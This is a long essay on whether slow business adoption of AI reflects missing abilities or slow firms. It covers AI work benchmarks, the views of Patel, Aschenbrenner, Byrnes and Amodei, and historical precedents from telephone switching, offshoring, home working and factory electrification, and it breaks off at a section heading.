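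In late 2025, AI couldn't do an animation studio's work, as Patel's account would predict, and this explains slow adoption there without invoking cautious managers or rigid workflows. For an office that mostly writes reports and looks things up, GDPval suggests that AI could already do many of the tasks, so a lack of ability on single tasks is a weaker explanation. Patel could still reply that those offices need someone who learns the job, which GDPval doesn't measure.

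According to the Center for AI Safety, the AI grader for OpenAI's GDPval agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

Other tests measure only how well an AI uses a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on one of these, OSWorld 2.0, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations, but the results suggest that AI is becoming faster and more accurate at using computers. That should help with projects like the bathroom, where the AI has to operate design software and look at what it has made.

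### Finishing a project and holding a job

All of these tests begin after somebody has decided what the work is. The freelancers who sold their projects to the Remote Labor Index also supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for anything missing, so every brief contains enough information to finish the project. The standard instructions to the AI include "Do not ask any questions." Some professionals had added features that the brief didn't mention, and the evaluators were told to ignore them. That is fair to the AI, but clients pay good professionals partly to notice what they need and haven't asked for.

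In a job, finding out what to do can take longer than doing it. In a test, an AI could be given a bookkeeper's bank statements for March and told to match them to the ledger. In a real office, the owner might say that money feels tight and ask whether something is wrong. Before anyone could write down a specific task, the bookkeeper has to work out whether to look at a customer who has stopped paying, an unplanned tax bill, or the owner's withdrawals.

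The ban on questions also puts the AI at a disadvantage. A human freelancer can send a draft, learn that the client dislikes the colours and change them the same afternoon. An AI tested on the index gets no feedback. One that fails 59% of projects on its own might fail far fewer with ten minutes of a client's attention. But the client would then be doing part of the work, so the result would be weaker evidence of whether the AI could replace a freelancer.

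Epoch's tasks come closer to a job, because the AI has to gather some of the context itself and the judge is the actual employer. Even so, someone at Epoch chose the tasks and wrote the rubrics. Set against the conditions for a drop-in remote worker, the two tests cover the following ground:

| Condition | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | Partly: real files, but a complete brief and no conversation | Largely: the AI has to gather context |
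| Same tools | Partly: professional programs, but no access to the client's live systems | Partly: the tasks require tools that staff use |
| Comparable reliability | Yes, on a single project | Yes, against the standard for Epoch's staff |
| On-the-job learning | No | Only from examples within a task |
| Answerability | No | No |
| No redesign | No: there is no firm to redesign | No: Epoch picks out tasks from existing jobs |

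GDPval mainly tests reliability on single tasks, and OSWorld 2.0 mainly tests the use of tools. None of the four tests shows whether an AI gets better at a job over six months. The Remote Labor Index could hardly show this, because its 240 projects come from unrelated clients, and what an AI learned from a project about a ring would not help it with one about a bathroom.

The 41.3% figure is also not a share of jobs. A freelance animator has to find clients, agree a price, interpret vague requests and argue about late payment, but the index includes only the animation. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out, such as tutoring and project management, which consist largely of dealing with other people.

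## The argument that capable AI would spread as easily as a new hire

Even if an AI passed all of these tests and could work out for itself what needed doing, firms would still have to adopt it. Aschenbrenner, Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes all think this would be easy, because employers absorb capable newcomers whenever they hire someone.

### The "sonic boom"

Aschenbrenner expected the economic gains from AI to arrive in a jump, which he called a "sonic boom". Models weaker than a drop-in remote worker need a lot of integration work, which he calls "schlep". Before such a model is useful, a firm has to connect it to its systems, give it permissions, check its output and redesign workflows around it. A drop-in remote worker would need far less of this work, and it could arrive while most firms are still integrating the weaker models.

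Suppose an insurer starts a project in January 2027 to have AI process household claims. It has to clean up its records, connect the model to its claims software, write new procedures and retrain staff. The project costs $2 million a year, will finish in December 2029, and should save $3 million a year from then on. But in January 2029, a developer releases an AI that can use the existing software, read the old files as they are, and ask the claims handlers when it is unsure. By spring the AI is processing claims. The insurer gets nothing from AI for two years, then most of the benefit within a few months, and has wasted $4 million on integration. If thousands of firms were at the same stage, the jump would show up in national statistics.

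The jump is smaller if integration is faster or the new system needs more of it. If the insurer's project had taken only one year, the savings would have begun in 2028, and the new system would have added to them. If the new system had also needed clean records, the insurer's two years of cleaning would have helped prepare for it. Aschenbrenner called the boom plausible, not certain, and thought regulation or social choices could easily slow AI's arrival in medicine and law.

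Anyone who expects the boom has a reason to wait for it. An insurer that expected the better system in 2029 would be foolish to begin a $6 million project that would never pay for itself. If it waited, it would look the same in the 2027 adoption figures as an insurer whose managers thought AI was useless.

### The hiring argument

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Byrnes's reply to people who say that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy. Byrnes asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" manage to integrate immediately. Whatever the answer, he writes, AGI will be able to do those things too.

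*Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* uses the history of steam engines and electric motors to predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In October 2024, a commenter on the essay made the same comparison, replying that the forecast depends on which past cases you compare AI with. New technologies take decades to integrate, the commenter argued, but an educated, entrepreneurial immigrant takes years, months or even weeks, because immigrants look for opportunities themselves. The commenter didn't think AI could do this yet.

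Patel uses the comparison to draw a conclusion about today's AI. His argument has five steps:

1. Firms absorb skilled newcomers quickly, without rebuilding their work around them.
2. An AI with a skilled worker's abilities would be easier to absorb than a person.
3. Such an AI would therefore spread quickly.
4. Outside coding, AI has not spread quickly.
5. Today's AI therefore lacks abilities that skilled workers have.

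Patel calls the diffusion lag "cope" because of the fifth step. The first three steps are a forecast about an AI that doesn't exist yet, and you can accept them without accepting the conclusion.

### Do firms absorb newcomers quickly?

Evidence on skilled immigrants in the United States gives the first premise some support. When too many firms apply for H-1B visas, which let them employ skilled foreigners, the government holds a lottery. *Measuring Benefits of High Skilled Immigration* (2025) finds that firms that win produce 27% more than otherwise identical firms that lose, and employ no fewer Americans. Because the lottery is random, the extra output very probably comes from the new staff. But these firms had already found someone they wanted to hire and a job for that person, and the 27% figure doesn't measure how long the newcomers took to become useful.

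Another commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* doubted that the median immigrant integrates much within months. The commenter granted that someone with a strong reputation at home might become a managing director at JP Morgan Chase and soon run an important desk, but thought this was true of fewer than one immigrant in 10,000. Somebody replied that people have to eat, which is hard without working, and the sceptic answered that odd jobs are enough for that. One was using "integrate" to mean finding paid work, which can take weeks, and the other to mean holding a responsible position, which usually takes much longer.

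Byrnes avoids this objection by writing only about immigrants who are highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial. That makes the first premise more believable, but it weakens Patel's conclusion. Slow adoption then shows only that AI falls short of exceptional people, as most employees do. A typical bookkeeper does useful work in an office that somebody else organised. An AI could be as good as that bookkeeper and still need a firm to organise its work, which is a large part of integration.

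### Would an AI be easier to take on than a person?

Patel argues that an AI could read a company's entire Slack and shared drive within minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. He adds that hiring people resembles a lemons market, because employers often can't tell good candidates from bad ones in advance, and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that had found a good AI could start another copy of it.

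An AI that can read all of a company's documents in minutes learns only what somebody has written down. In *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage*, published in July 2025, Mollick argues that firms depend heavily on unwritten rules and undocumented processes. He describes research by Ruthanne Huising, who studied teams of employees as they mapped how their companies worked. The teams found duplicated effort, semi-official ways of getting things done, and entire processes whose output nobody used. When one manager walked the CEO through the map, the CEO sat down and put his head on the table. An AI that read that company's shared drive would have learned the same incorrect official version that the CEO had believed.

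New employees face the same mess, so Patel would count an AI's failure to deal with it as a missing ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a dinner with a biologist who had recently been checking slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed why people are useful. Each lab prepares its slides differently, and every job involves a hundred such small judgements a day, so a separate training project for each would cost more than it saved. A person can learn the difference from a few corrections.

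Mollick's point therefore explains why AI is hard to use in a real company, but it doesn't show that the company is what has to change. He also describes how AI might get around the mess. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods with more computing power tend to beat AI systems built around human expertise. Mollick asked two AI agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent, to chart the ratings of the best chess players and chess computers over time. Manus worked from detailed instructions its developers had written by hand, including how to make a to-do list. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent by rating its finished work, without prescribing a method. ChatGPT agent found more credible sources, and its spreadsheet version of the chart worked, while Manus's contained errors.

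By analogy, a firm could define what a good sales report looks like and let the AI find its own way to produce one. Mollick left open whether this would work, and one chart is slim evidence. The approach also needs plenty of examples and a clear idea of a good result. A large firm may have thousands of old sales reports for the AI to learn from, but it draws up its budget only once a year. A consultant to non-profits commented under the post that a meeting can look useless and still hold a team together, which is hard to include in a definition of good output. Mollick was firmer in a conversation with Insight Partners (2026), an investment firm, where he argued that established firms keep an advantage only where the process itself creates the value.

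In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes a more radical version of the argument. He expects that nobody will have to do research and development to fit AI to each new use, such as industrial design. He compares this to the way 8 billion people have basically the same brain design, and any of them who wants to do industrial design can figure it out. He writes that economists, by contrast, expect people to do that research and development, and that many AI researchers expect AI to take it over eventually.

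But Byrnes doesn't believe large language models will ever be able to do this, however much developers improve them. He expects it from a different kind of algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. Aschenbrenner expected improved versions of existing models to be about as easy to integrate. How quickly firms adopt Claude or GPT is therefore a test of Aschenbrenner's forecast, but it is little evidence for or against Byrnes's.

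### One hire and a thousand hires

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that slow diffusion is real and only partly due to AI's limitations. His example was Claude Code, which is very easy to set up. He saw no reason why a developer at a large company should start using it later than one at a start-up. But a large company has to complete legal and security reviews, and its leaders have to decide that it makes sense to spend, say, $50 million. They also have to explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan how to introduce the product to perhaps 3,000 developers. Someone has to change the security permissions and rewrite the old program that checks code before its release. Amodei said the model can do the rewriting once someone tells it to.

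Amodei's figures come to about $17,000 per developer, which is small compared with most developers' salaries. A team's manager could probably approve that much for one person quickly, but senior executives have to approve spending $50 million. The comparison with a new hire works best for a single AI worker, but AI would have its greatest economic effect when firms took on thousands of them.

In a comment on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, the person who runs the website Gwern.net described an immediate switch to AI. They had been asking artists about decorative initial letters, and a good set could have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. When AI image generators became good enough, they dropped the search that same night. They later made ten letters for a Halloween theme, which would have been far too expensive to commission. They concluded that AI spreads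 slowly when it helps workers but can spread instantly when it replaces them. But an insurer can't decide whether to replace its claims department this way. The Gwern.net owner was the customer, the manager, the budget holder and the judge of quality, and could see at a glance whether a letter looked right.

Adding many workers at once also creates more work for managers. If the insurer's managers spend two hours a week reviewing each new claims handler's work, a thousand new handlers would require 2,000 hours of review a week, or 50 full-time managers. If the newcomers are copies of one AI that can learn from feedback, a manager may be able to correct all of them at once. But the copies will also share any fault that the vetting missed. If an AI bookkeeper misreads a tax rule, for example, every copy will make the same mistake for its clients. A careful firm would therefore vet the AI for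 longer than it would vet one person, which takes away some of the time that copying saves.

In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a reader told Byrnes that growing organisations can become less efficient because they need more managers and meetings. Byrnes replied that this limits a single firm but not the whole market, because if one firm becomes bloated, several others can do the same work with less bureaucracy and undercut it. He also expected AGI to make coordination much easier. His reply is a good answer about how large the market could eventually become, but a weaker one about how quickly it would get there, because the new firms would still have to win customers from the old ones.

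Patel replied to Amodei that people hire all the time, even though it is a hassle, and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages because workers are useful. An insurer that needs a thousand claims handlers goes through the budgets, contracts and background checks required to recruit them. If an AI were as useful as those workers, the insurer would have the same reason to go through the approvals needed to adopt it.

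Patel accepted that diffusion would cause "a slight slowdown", but he objected to the claim that AI is basically at AGI already and only diffusion is holding it back. Amodei didn't believe that either, and said that if such an AI existed, "we would know it." They mainly disagreed about the length of the delay. Amodei was unsure how soon after very powerful AI arrived its developers would earn trillions in revenue. He thought it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he was sceptical that it would take that long. Employers have replaced thousands of workers before, with automatic telephone exchanges and offshore offices, and those cases offer some evidence about how long the delay might be.

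### Does slow spread show that abilities are missing?

Patel's main evidence for the fourth step is revenue. He wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies would willingly spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it had reached AGI, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He put AI companies' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of that. He attributed the gap to models being "nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers".

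An AI developer's revenue depends on price as well as on what the AI can do. Suppose an AI did everything a bookkeeper on $60,000 a year does, and its developer charged $600 a year. The developer would earn 1% of the old wage bill even though the AI did all the work. Patel expects fierce competition between AI companies, which should push prices down. Low prices could explain some of the factor of 10,000, but probably not all of it.

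Adoption figures also can't support Patel's conclusion unless he first shows that firms would have adopted a capable AI quickly. Someone might start with even odds that today's AI has the abilities it needs. If it lacks them, slow spread is, say, 95% likely. If it has them, Patel would consider slow spread unlikely, say 10%. Seeing slow spread should then raise this person's confidence that abilities are missing from 50% to 90%. But if firms take years to adopt almost anything new, slow spread might be 80% likely even with a capable AI, and seeing it would raise their confidence only to 54%.

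Missing abilities and slow firms can also cause a delay together. Suppose an AI handles 80% of an insurer's claims well but can't identify the other 20%. Before using it, the insurer has to build a system that identifies those claims and sends them to people. There would be no delay if the AI were good enough not to need this system, or if the insurer were fast enough to have built it already, so there is no sensible way to say what percentage of the delay comes from the AI's limits and what percentage from the insurer's slowness.

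Patel's argument makes him "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". If adoption is slow because AI lacks certain abilities, it should speed up greatly once AI has them. But he doesn't expect a sudden jump, because he thinks AI's on-the-job learning will improve gradually and may take another five to ten years to reach the human level. By 2030 he expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work. Even if an AI with every needed ability would be as easy to take on as a new employee, the economic gains will come in a jump only if the last missing abilities arrive close together.

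### Evidence that could separate the causes

If new firms get far more from the same AI model than older firms in the same business, the model isn't what is holding the older firms back. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* looks at firms that started between 2019 and 2025 and finds that newer ones were more likely to use AI services from the outset. That fits the idea that old routines make AI harder to adopt. But AI also improved a great deal over those years, so a firm that opened in 2025 had better products available in its first month than one that opened in 2019. A fairer test would compare how older and newer firms used the same model in 2025.

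OpenAI is an extreme case of a workplace that suits AI. *Twilight of the Chatbots Inside the Fortune 100* reports Mollick's finding that a quarter of OpenAI's staff ran four or more agents a week, and that use had spread evenly across engineering, legal and human resources. If the same agents do much less at an ordinary company, their abilities can't fully explain the difference. But OpenAI's staff are unusually good at using AI and keen to do so, and Mollick cautions that his findings may not apply to typical firms.

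The opposite comparison is between two models at the same firm. If an insurer fails with one model and succeeds with its successor a month later, without reorganising anything, the first model lacked something. Amodei told Patel that large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they had adopted Anthropic's API, which lets them build Claude into their own software. Some were taking shortcuts in their purchasing process because they found Claude Code so productive. This supports Patel's case because it suggests companies will bypass bureaucracy when a product is useful enough. But Claude Code comes ready to use, while companies have to build something with the API, so they may have adopted Claude Code faster partly because Anthropic had already done the integration work.

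A third test is to follow one model for several years after its release. If firms get more and more value from the unchanged model, they were learning to use abilities it already had. This test is difficult to run because most firms switch to a newer model within months.

Aschenbrenner's forecast will be easier to check once a strong enough AI arrives. If he is right, an insurer that never started an integration project should catch up almost immediately with one that spent two years cleaning its records and connecting its software. If the prepared insurer stays well ahead, even the strongest AI still needs that integration work.

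## Earlier substitutes for workers: telephone switching, offshoring and home working

Employers have had earlier chances to give existing jobs to machines or to people far away. AT&T, the American telephone company, took almost 60 years to replace its local operators with automatic switches. In 2007 an economist estimated that tens of millions of American jobs could move abroad, but firms kept most of them in the United States. In the spring of 2020, however, more than half of American working days moved into people's homes in about two months.

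Telephone switching, offshoring and home working resemble a drop-in remote worker more than electric motors or computers do, because the work stayed much the same. The employer mainly had to decide who or what would do it, or where.

### How AT&T replaced its operators

By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were telephone operators. When a caller picked up the phone, a light came on at a switchboard. An operator asked whom the caller wanted and plugged a wire into the right socket, or passed the call to a second operator who completed the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), which is based partly on AT&T's archives, reports that at busy times the first operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000.

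Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. The story goes that the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and sent Strowger's calls to him. In the system later based on his invention, turning a dial on the caller's phone sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches until the two lines connected.

AT&T tested automatic switching equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended them for large cities, where the engineers expected the company to need 70–80% fewer operators. The company installed its first dial phones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. About 32% of its phones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940. It converted its last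 exchange, on an island off California, in June 1978.

People who cite this case can therefore put the delay at either 90 years or 60. The 90-year figure exaggerates how slow AT&T was, because for most of the first 30 years the machine was worse than a person. Patel's explanation for slow AI adoption, that the technology still lacks something workers have, fits those 30 years well but the next 60 less well.

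### Why the switch was hard to install

AT&T had built its business around operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets AT&T used to bill customers, and helped callers who didn't know a number or had trouble with the line. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T eventually solved this by printing letters next to the digits, so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name.

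AT&T also had to replace handsets and directories, hire mechanics, and sometimes put up new buildings. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Customers had to learn to dial, and the company taught them through newspapers, radio and short films at the cinema. Some resented having to do the operator's work.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might put off automation even when the machine is good. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines a task of its own with a shared task, which at AT&T was connecting calls. Automating either task saves half of an amount α. The firm saves a further amount β if both tasks use the same method, whether by hand or by machine, because they fit together. If an activity would otherwise cost $1, its running cost is:

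| What the firm automates | Cost per activity | With α = $0.20 and β = $0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | $0.85 |
| Only the shared task | 1 − α/2 | $0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | $0.65 |

In this example, automating everything saves 20 cents, but automating call switching alone adds 5 cents. Automating call switching alone raises costs whenever β is greater than α/2, however cheap the machine is. The firm therefore does best to wait until it can afford to automate everything.

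Aschenbrenner in effect predicts that β will be close to zero for a drop-in remote worker. An AI that reads the same emails and uses the same accounting program as its human colleagues fits their methods, so a firm could start with one job and benefit immediately. If the AI needs specially formatted records, it is more like Strowger's switch.

Automatic switching's poor fit with the rest of AT&T's business explains the early delay in adopting it better than the later delay. Even after AT&T had a standard procedure for converting exchanges, it left small towns until last because it had less to gain there. Operators' work became harder as the number of possible connections grew, and that number rises roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 subscribers has about 22 times as many as a town with 2,000, but about 500 times as many possible connections (about 1 billion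 compared with 2 million).

AT&T generally converted larger cities first, which fits this explanation. By 1940 automatic switching had reached 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500, and only 7% of the rest. The Great Depression and the Second World War also delayed the work. For much of the 60 years, then, AT&T was reasonably waiting until conversion would pay, so the delay provides little evidence of how long a firm needs to reorganise.

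AI could also reach small firms late if each has to pay for its own integration, because a bookkeeping office with three employees can't spread that cost over a thousand claims handlers the way an insurer can. But if the developer does the integration once and sells the result to everyone, the small office may need only a subscription.

AT&T faced little competition, so it may have been in no hurry to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because regulators let the company justify higher prices by pointing to its spending on equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither shows what competition would have done. None of these three cases tests Byrnes's argument that leaner rivals will undercut slow firms.

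The AT&T history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that firms need time to adapt to a new technology. Feigenbaum and Gross compare it with AI, which they suggest has spread quickly in self-contained uses, such as spotting fraudulent payments, and slowly where a task affects many other tasks.

The comparison is weaker for an AI that can do the whole job. The automatic switch did the operator's main task and almost nothing else. It couldn't understand a caller who asked for the pharmacy on Main Street, and it didn't write billing tickets. A machine that could do both would have let AT&T keep its old handsets, directories and exchange names. Patel could fairly count the switch as another technology that spread slowly because it lacked abilities the workers had.

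### What happened to the operators

The change took decades nationally but was sudden in any one town. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that an exchange typically needed two to three years of preparation, and then the changeover took a few minutes. An operator's prospects depended far more on when her own city switched than on the national average. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial phones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill city ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

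To find out what became of the operators, the two economists used family trees that genealogists had compiled online, which let them follow women from one census to the next even if the women had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that didn't, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

After a city automated its telephone switching, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50–80%. Women who had been operators before the change were about eight percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 fared worst, and were about seven points less likely to have any job. Among former operators who were still working, the change raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about ten points.

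Young women who entered the job market later were as likely to find work as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had rarely employed people in those jobs, and others took lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for the newly available workers. Employment recovered less in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand.

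It is doubtful that the same would happen with AI. Telephone operators made up about 2% of working women in 1920, and the switches that replaced them could only connect calls. A remote AI worker that replaced bookkeepers could probably also do much of the secretarial work that those bookkeepers might otherwise move into.

### Jobs that could have gone abroad

Unlike an automatic switch, a claims handler in Manila can understand an odd request, use the insurer's software, and get better at the job with experience. If adoption is slow mainly because substitutes lack these abilities, firms should have been eager to hire offshore workers once the internet made it practical, especially at lower wages.

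In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily firms could move the work to another country. He considered whether the work had to be done in a particular place and whether its quality would suffer at a distance. A janitor has to be in the building, for example, while a data-entry clerk doesn't. He estimated that 22–29% of American jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two, but declined to predict how many would actually be moved abroad.

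Twelve years later, *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's scores with job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. Of the 26 occupations with available figures that Blinder had called highly offshorable, 15, including actuaries, had gained jobs and 11, including data entry, had lost them. Together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019).

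Ozimek found that the occupations with high scores had instead shifted towards home working within the United States. American clients on Upwork can hire freelancers from almost anywhere, but they hired more Americans than people of any other nationality. Upwork published the report and profits from remote work, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The comparison shows that the mass losses many people feared hadn't happened, but it can't show how many jobs went abroad, because an occupation can lose jobs to India and still grow if demand for its work rises fast enough.

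Part of the explanation is that sending work abroad takes preparation. A firm usually has to write down how it does the work and decide which parts can be done elsewhere. An insurer might have workers abroad enter claim forms into its system, following a rule for each field, but keep disputed claims at home because handlers settle them by talking to colleagues and repairers. The insurer has then moved some tasks and redesigned the remaining jobs, so even a capable human abroad can fail to meet the "no redesign" condition.

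Figures from the early 2000s are consistent with this kind of division. According to a critique of Blinder published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the number of American computer programmers fell by 68,000, or nearly 15%. Between 2002 and 2005, four other computer occupations that Blinder also considered offshorable, including software engineering, grew by about 210,000. The critique describes most Indian software workers of the time as coders doing routine work. The figures don't show how many of the lost programming jobs went to India, so this evidence is only suggestive.

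Offshoring is the hardest of these precedents to square with Patel and Byrnes's hiring argument, which starts from the fact that firms absorb skilled newcomers quickly. Offshore workers were human and often cheap, but firms still didn't move most of the jobs offshore. These workers could learn on the job, so a lack of that ability can't explain why the jobs stayed.

They could reply that the offshore worker had other handicaps. Ozimek reports that many American clients value a shared language and culture, and he argues that quality matters more than cost in skilled work. Time differences also make it harder to work together. An AI could write fluent American English and answer at any hour, and its developer could run more copies without bidding up wages in Manila. But the insurer would still have to supervise a worker it never meets and trust that worker with customers' records, much as it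 does when it sends work abroad.

Like Dingel and Neiman's 37% for home working, Blinder's estimate counts jobs that could move, and most of those on his list stayed.

### Home working in 2020

In 2020 employers found out how many jobs could be done from home. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) combines older surveys, in which people recorded how they spent a day, with a monthly survey that began in May 2020. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figure from that monthly survey.

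| Date | Share of paid full working days spent at home in the US |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.4% |
| 2019 | 7% |
| May 2020 | 61.5% |
| June 2023 | 28% |
| July 2026 | about 26% |

The May 2020 figure covers only people who were still working, so it leaves out waiters and shop assistants who had lost their jobs. Even so, the share rose roughly ninefold within about two months of the first lockdowns. About three-fifths of that increase had disappeared by 2023, but the share has been fairly stable since. Barrero and colleagues calculate that the lasting increase equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace.

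Firms could switch to home working this quickly because the technology was already in place. Zoom, Slack and Dropbox didn't exist in 2000, but by 2020 they were ready for use on a large scale. More than 70% of American adults had broadband at home by 2018. The economists Eberly, Haskel and Mizen estimate that output in six rich countries, which fell by about 13%, would have fallen by about 23% if people had been able to use only what was at their workplaces.

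Nearly everyone also had to change at once. Before 2020, a firm that let its staff work from home still had customers and suppliers who expected to meet in person, and it couldn't easily learn how well remote work would go if those customers and suppliers worked remotely too. Firms found out during the lockdowns. Barrero and colleagues find that most American workers were pleasantly surprised by how productive they were at home, and that employers planned more home working after the pandemic where the surprise had been greater.

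Firms also had reason to fear that offering remote work first would attract the least productive workers, even though all firms might have gained from offering it. Emanuel and Harrington's *Working Remotely?* describes a Chinese call centre where staff became more productive at home but were half as likely to be promoted. Home working came to look like a choice for unproductive workers, and the firm dropped it. When every office closed, working from home no longer suggested that a worker was unproductive.

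The shift to home working supports the view that AI will spread quickly. The tools had gone largely unused for years, and then millions of managers rearranged their teams in a few weeks, so a long delay under normal conditions doesn't mean that firms need a long time to change. If AI adoption is slow for similar reasons, such as weak incentives and doubts about what others will do, it could speed up just as abruptly once those reasons disappear.

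But in 2020 firms kept the same workers. A bookkeeper working from home knew the same clients, was responsible for the same figures and could still phone the owner, so the firm didn't have to learn whether it could trust her. She also kept her job, so she had a reason to make home working succeed. People accepted lower quality too, for example when doctors saw patients over video. A firm that replaces its bookkeeper with an AI has to learn whether it can trust the AI, and its staff have less reason to help.

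Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, used the 2020 shift to home working to judge how easily remote work can replace work done in person. He reasoned that if remote work were a poor substitute, sending a third of the workforce home should have crippled the economy. But American GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and he thinks much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. He concludes that automating all remote work would at least double the American economy and would probably multiply it by ten.

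Barnett's forecast assumes that AI adds 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers as there are now, while the number of people available for physical work grows far less. In the 2020 shift to home working, by contrast, roughly the same people did much the same tasks in a different place. He also acknowledges that the evidence could instead mean that many office tasks had never needed an office. His calculation estimates how large the gain might eventually be but doesn't address how quickly firms would achieve it.

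How fast firms adopt AI will depend partly on whether anything pushes them as hard as the lockdowns pushed them into home working. A firm that ignores AI in 2027 can keep operating as usual the next day, and pressure from cheaper rivals would build much more slowly than pressure from the lockdowns did. Even after employers had tried home working, firms in the same industry made very different choices about it. In 2022, 45% of Honda's American job advertisements for engineers offered some remote work, compared with 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and none at Tesla.

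## Why electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity

Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, and firms used both for years before becoming much more productive. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but output per hour in manufacturing didn't start rising quickly until the 1920s. American companies bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, while productivity growth in the wider economy nearly stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor are among those who cite such cases to argue that AI will change the economy slowly.

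### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between electricity and computers famous in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). He defended it with ten more years of figures in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Devine used engineers' reports from the time of electrification to reconstruct what happened on the factory floor.

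In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown in the engine could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, even if that didn't match the order of the work.

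Most manufacturers who bought a large electric motor in the 1880s and early 1890s used it to turn the same shafts. In a textile mill, one motor could drive more than a thousand looms. The factory otherwise stayed the same, although a mill could now draw power from a river some distance away, and small firms often paid less for electricity than for running a small steam engine.

In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. General Electric used 43 motors at its plant in Schenectady, New York, and could switch off any department that had no work. This arrangement typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

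A few firms removed the shafts and put a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. They could then place the machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance. Cranes could pass overhead where the belts had been, and a firm could enlarge one department without stopping the others. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% with the same workers, machines and floor space. These manufacturers had chosen electricity and were keen to talk about it, so the typical gain was probably smaller, though it would still have been many times the saving on coal.

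Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the power sources of American factories at ten-year intervals. The table sets electricity's share beside output per hour:

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) | What the motors mostly turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | The old long shafts |
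| 1899 | 5% | 146 | Long shafts, or short ones for groups of machines |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | Short shafts for groups of machines |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | Short shafts, and more and more single machines |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | Single machines |

Electricity's share of factory power rose tenfold between 1899 and 1919, but output per hour grew by only 14% from 1899 to 1909 and 12% from 1909 to 1919. It then grew by 72% from 1919 to 1929. Nobody collected figures on how factories connected their motors, so the last column is approximate. Devine infers from textbooks, technical debates and machine designs that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War.

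The timing suggests that factories gained little from motors until they changed their layout. David points out that some delay would have occurred anyway. When a cost-saving technology spreads along the usual S-shaped curve, output shifts to the new method fastest at around the halfway mark, and the effect on productivity growth peaks slightly later. Factories passed the halfway mark in about 1919.

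### Why the new factories took so long

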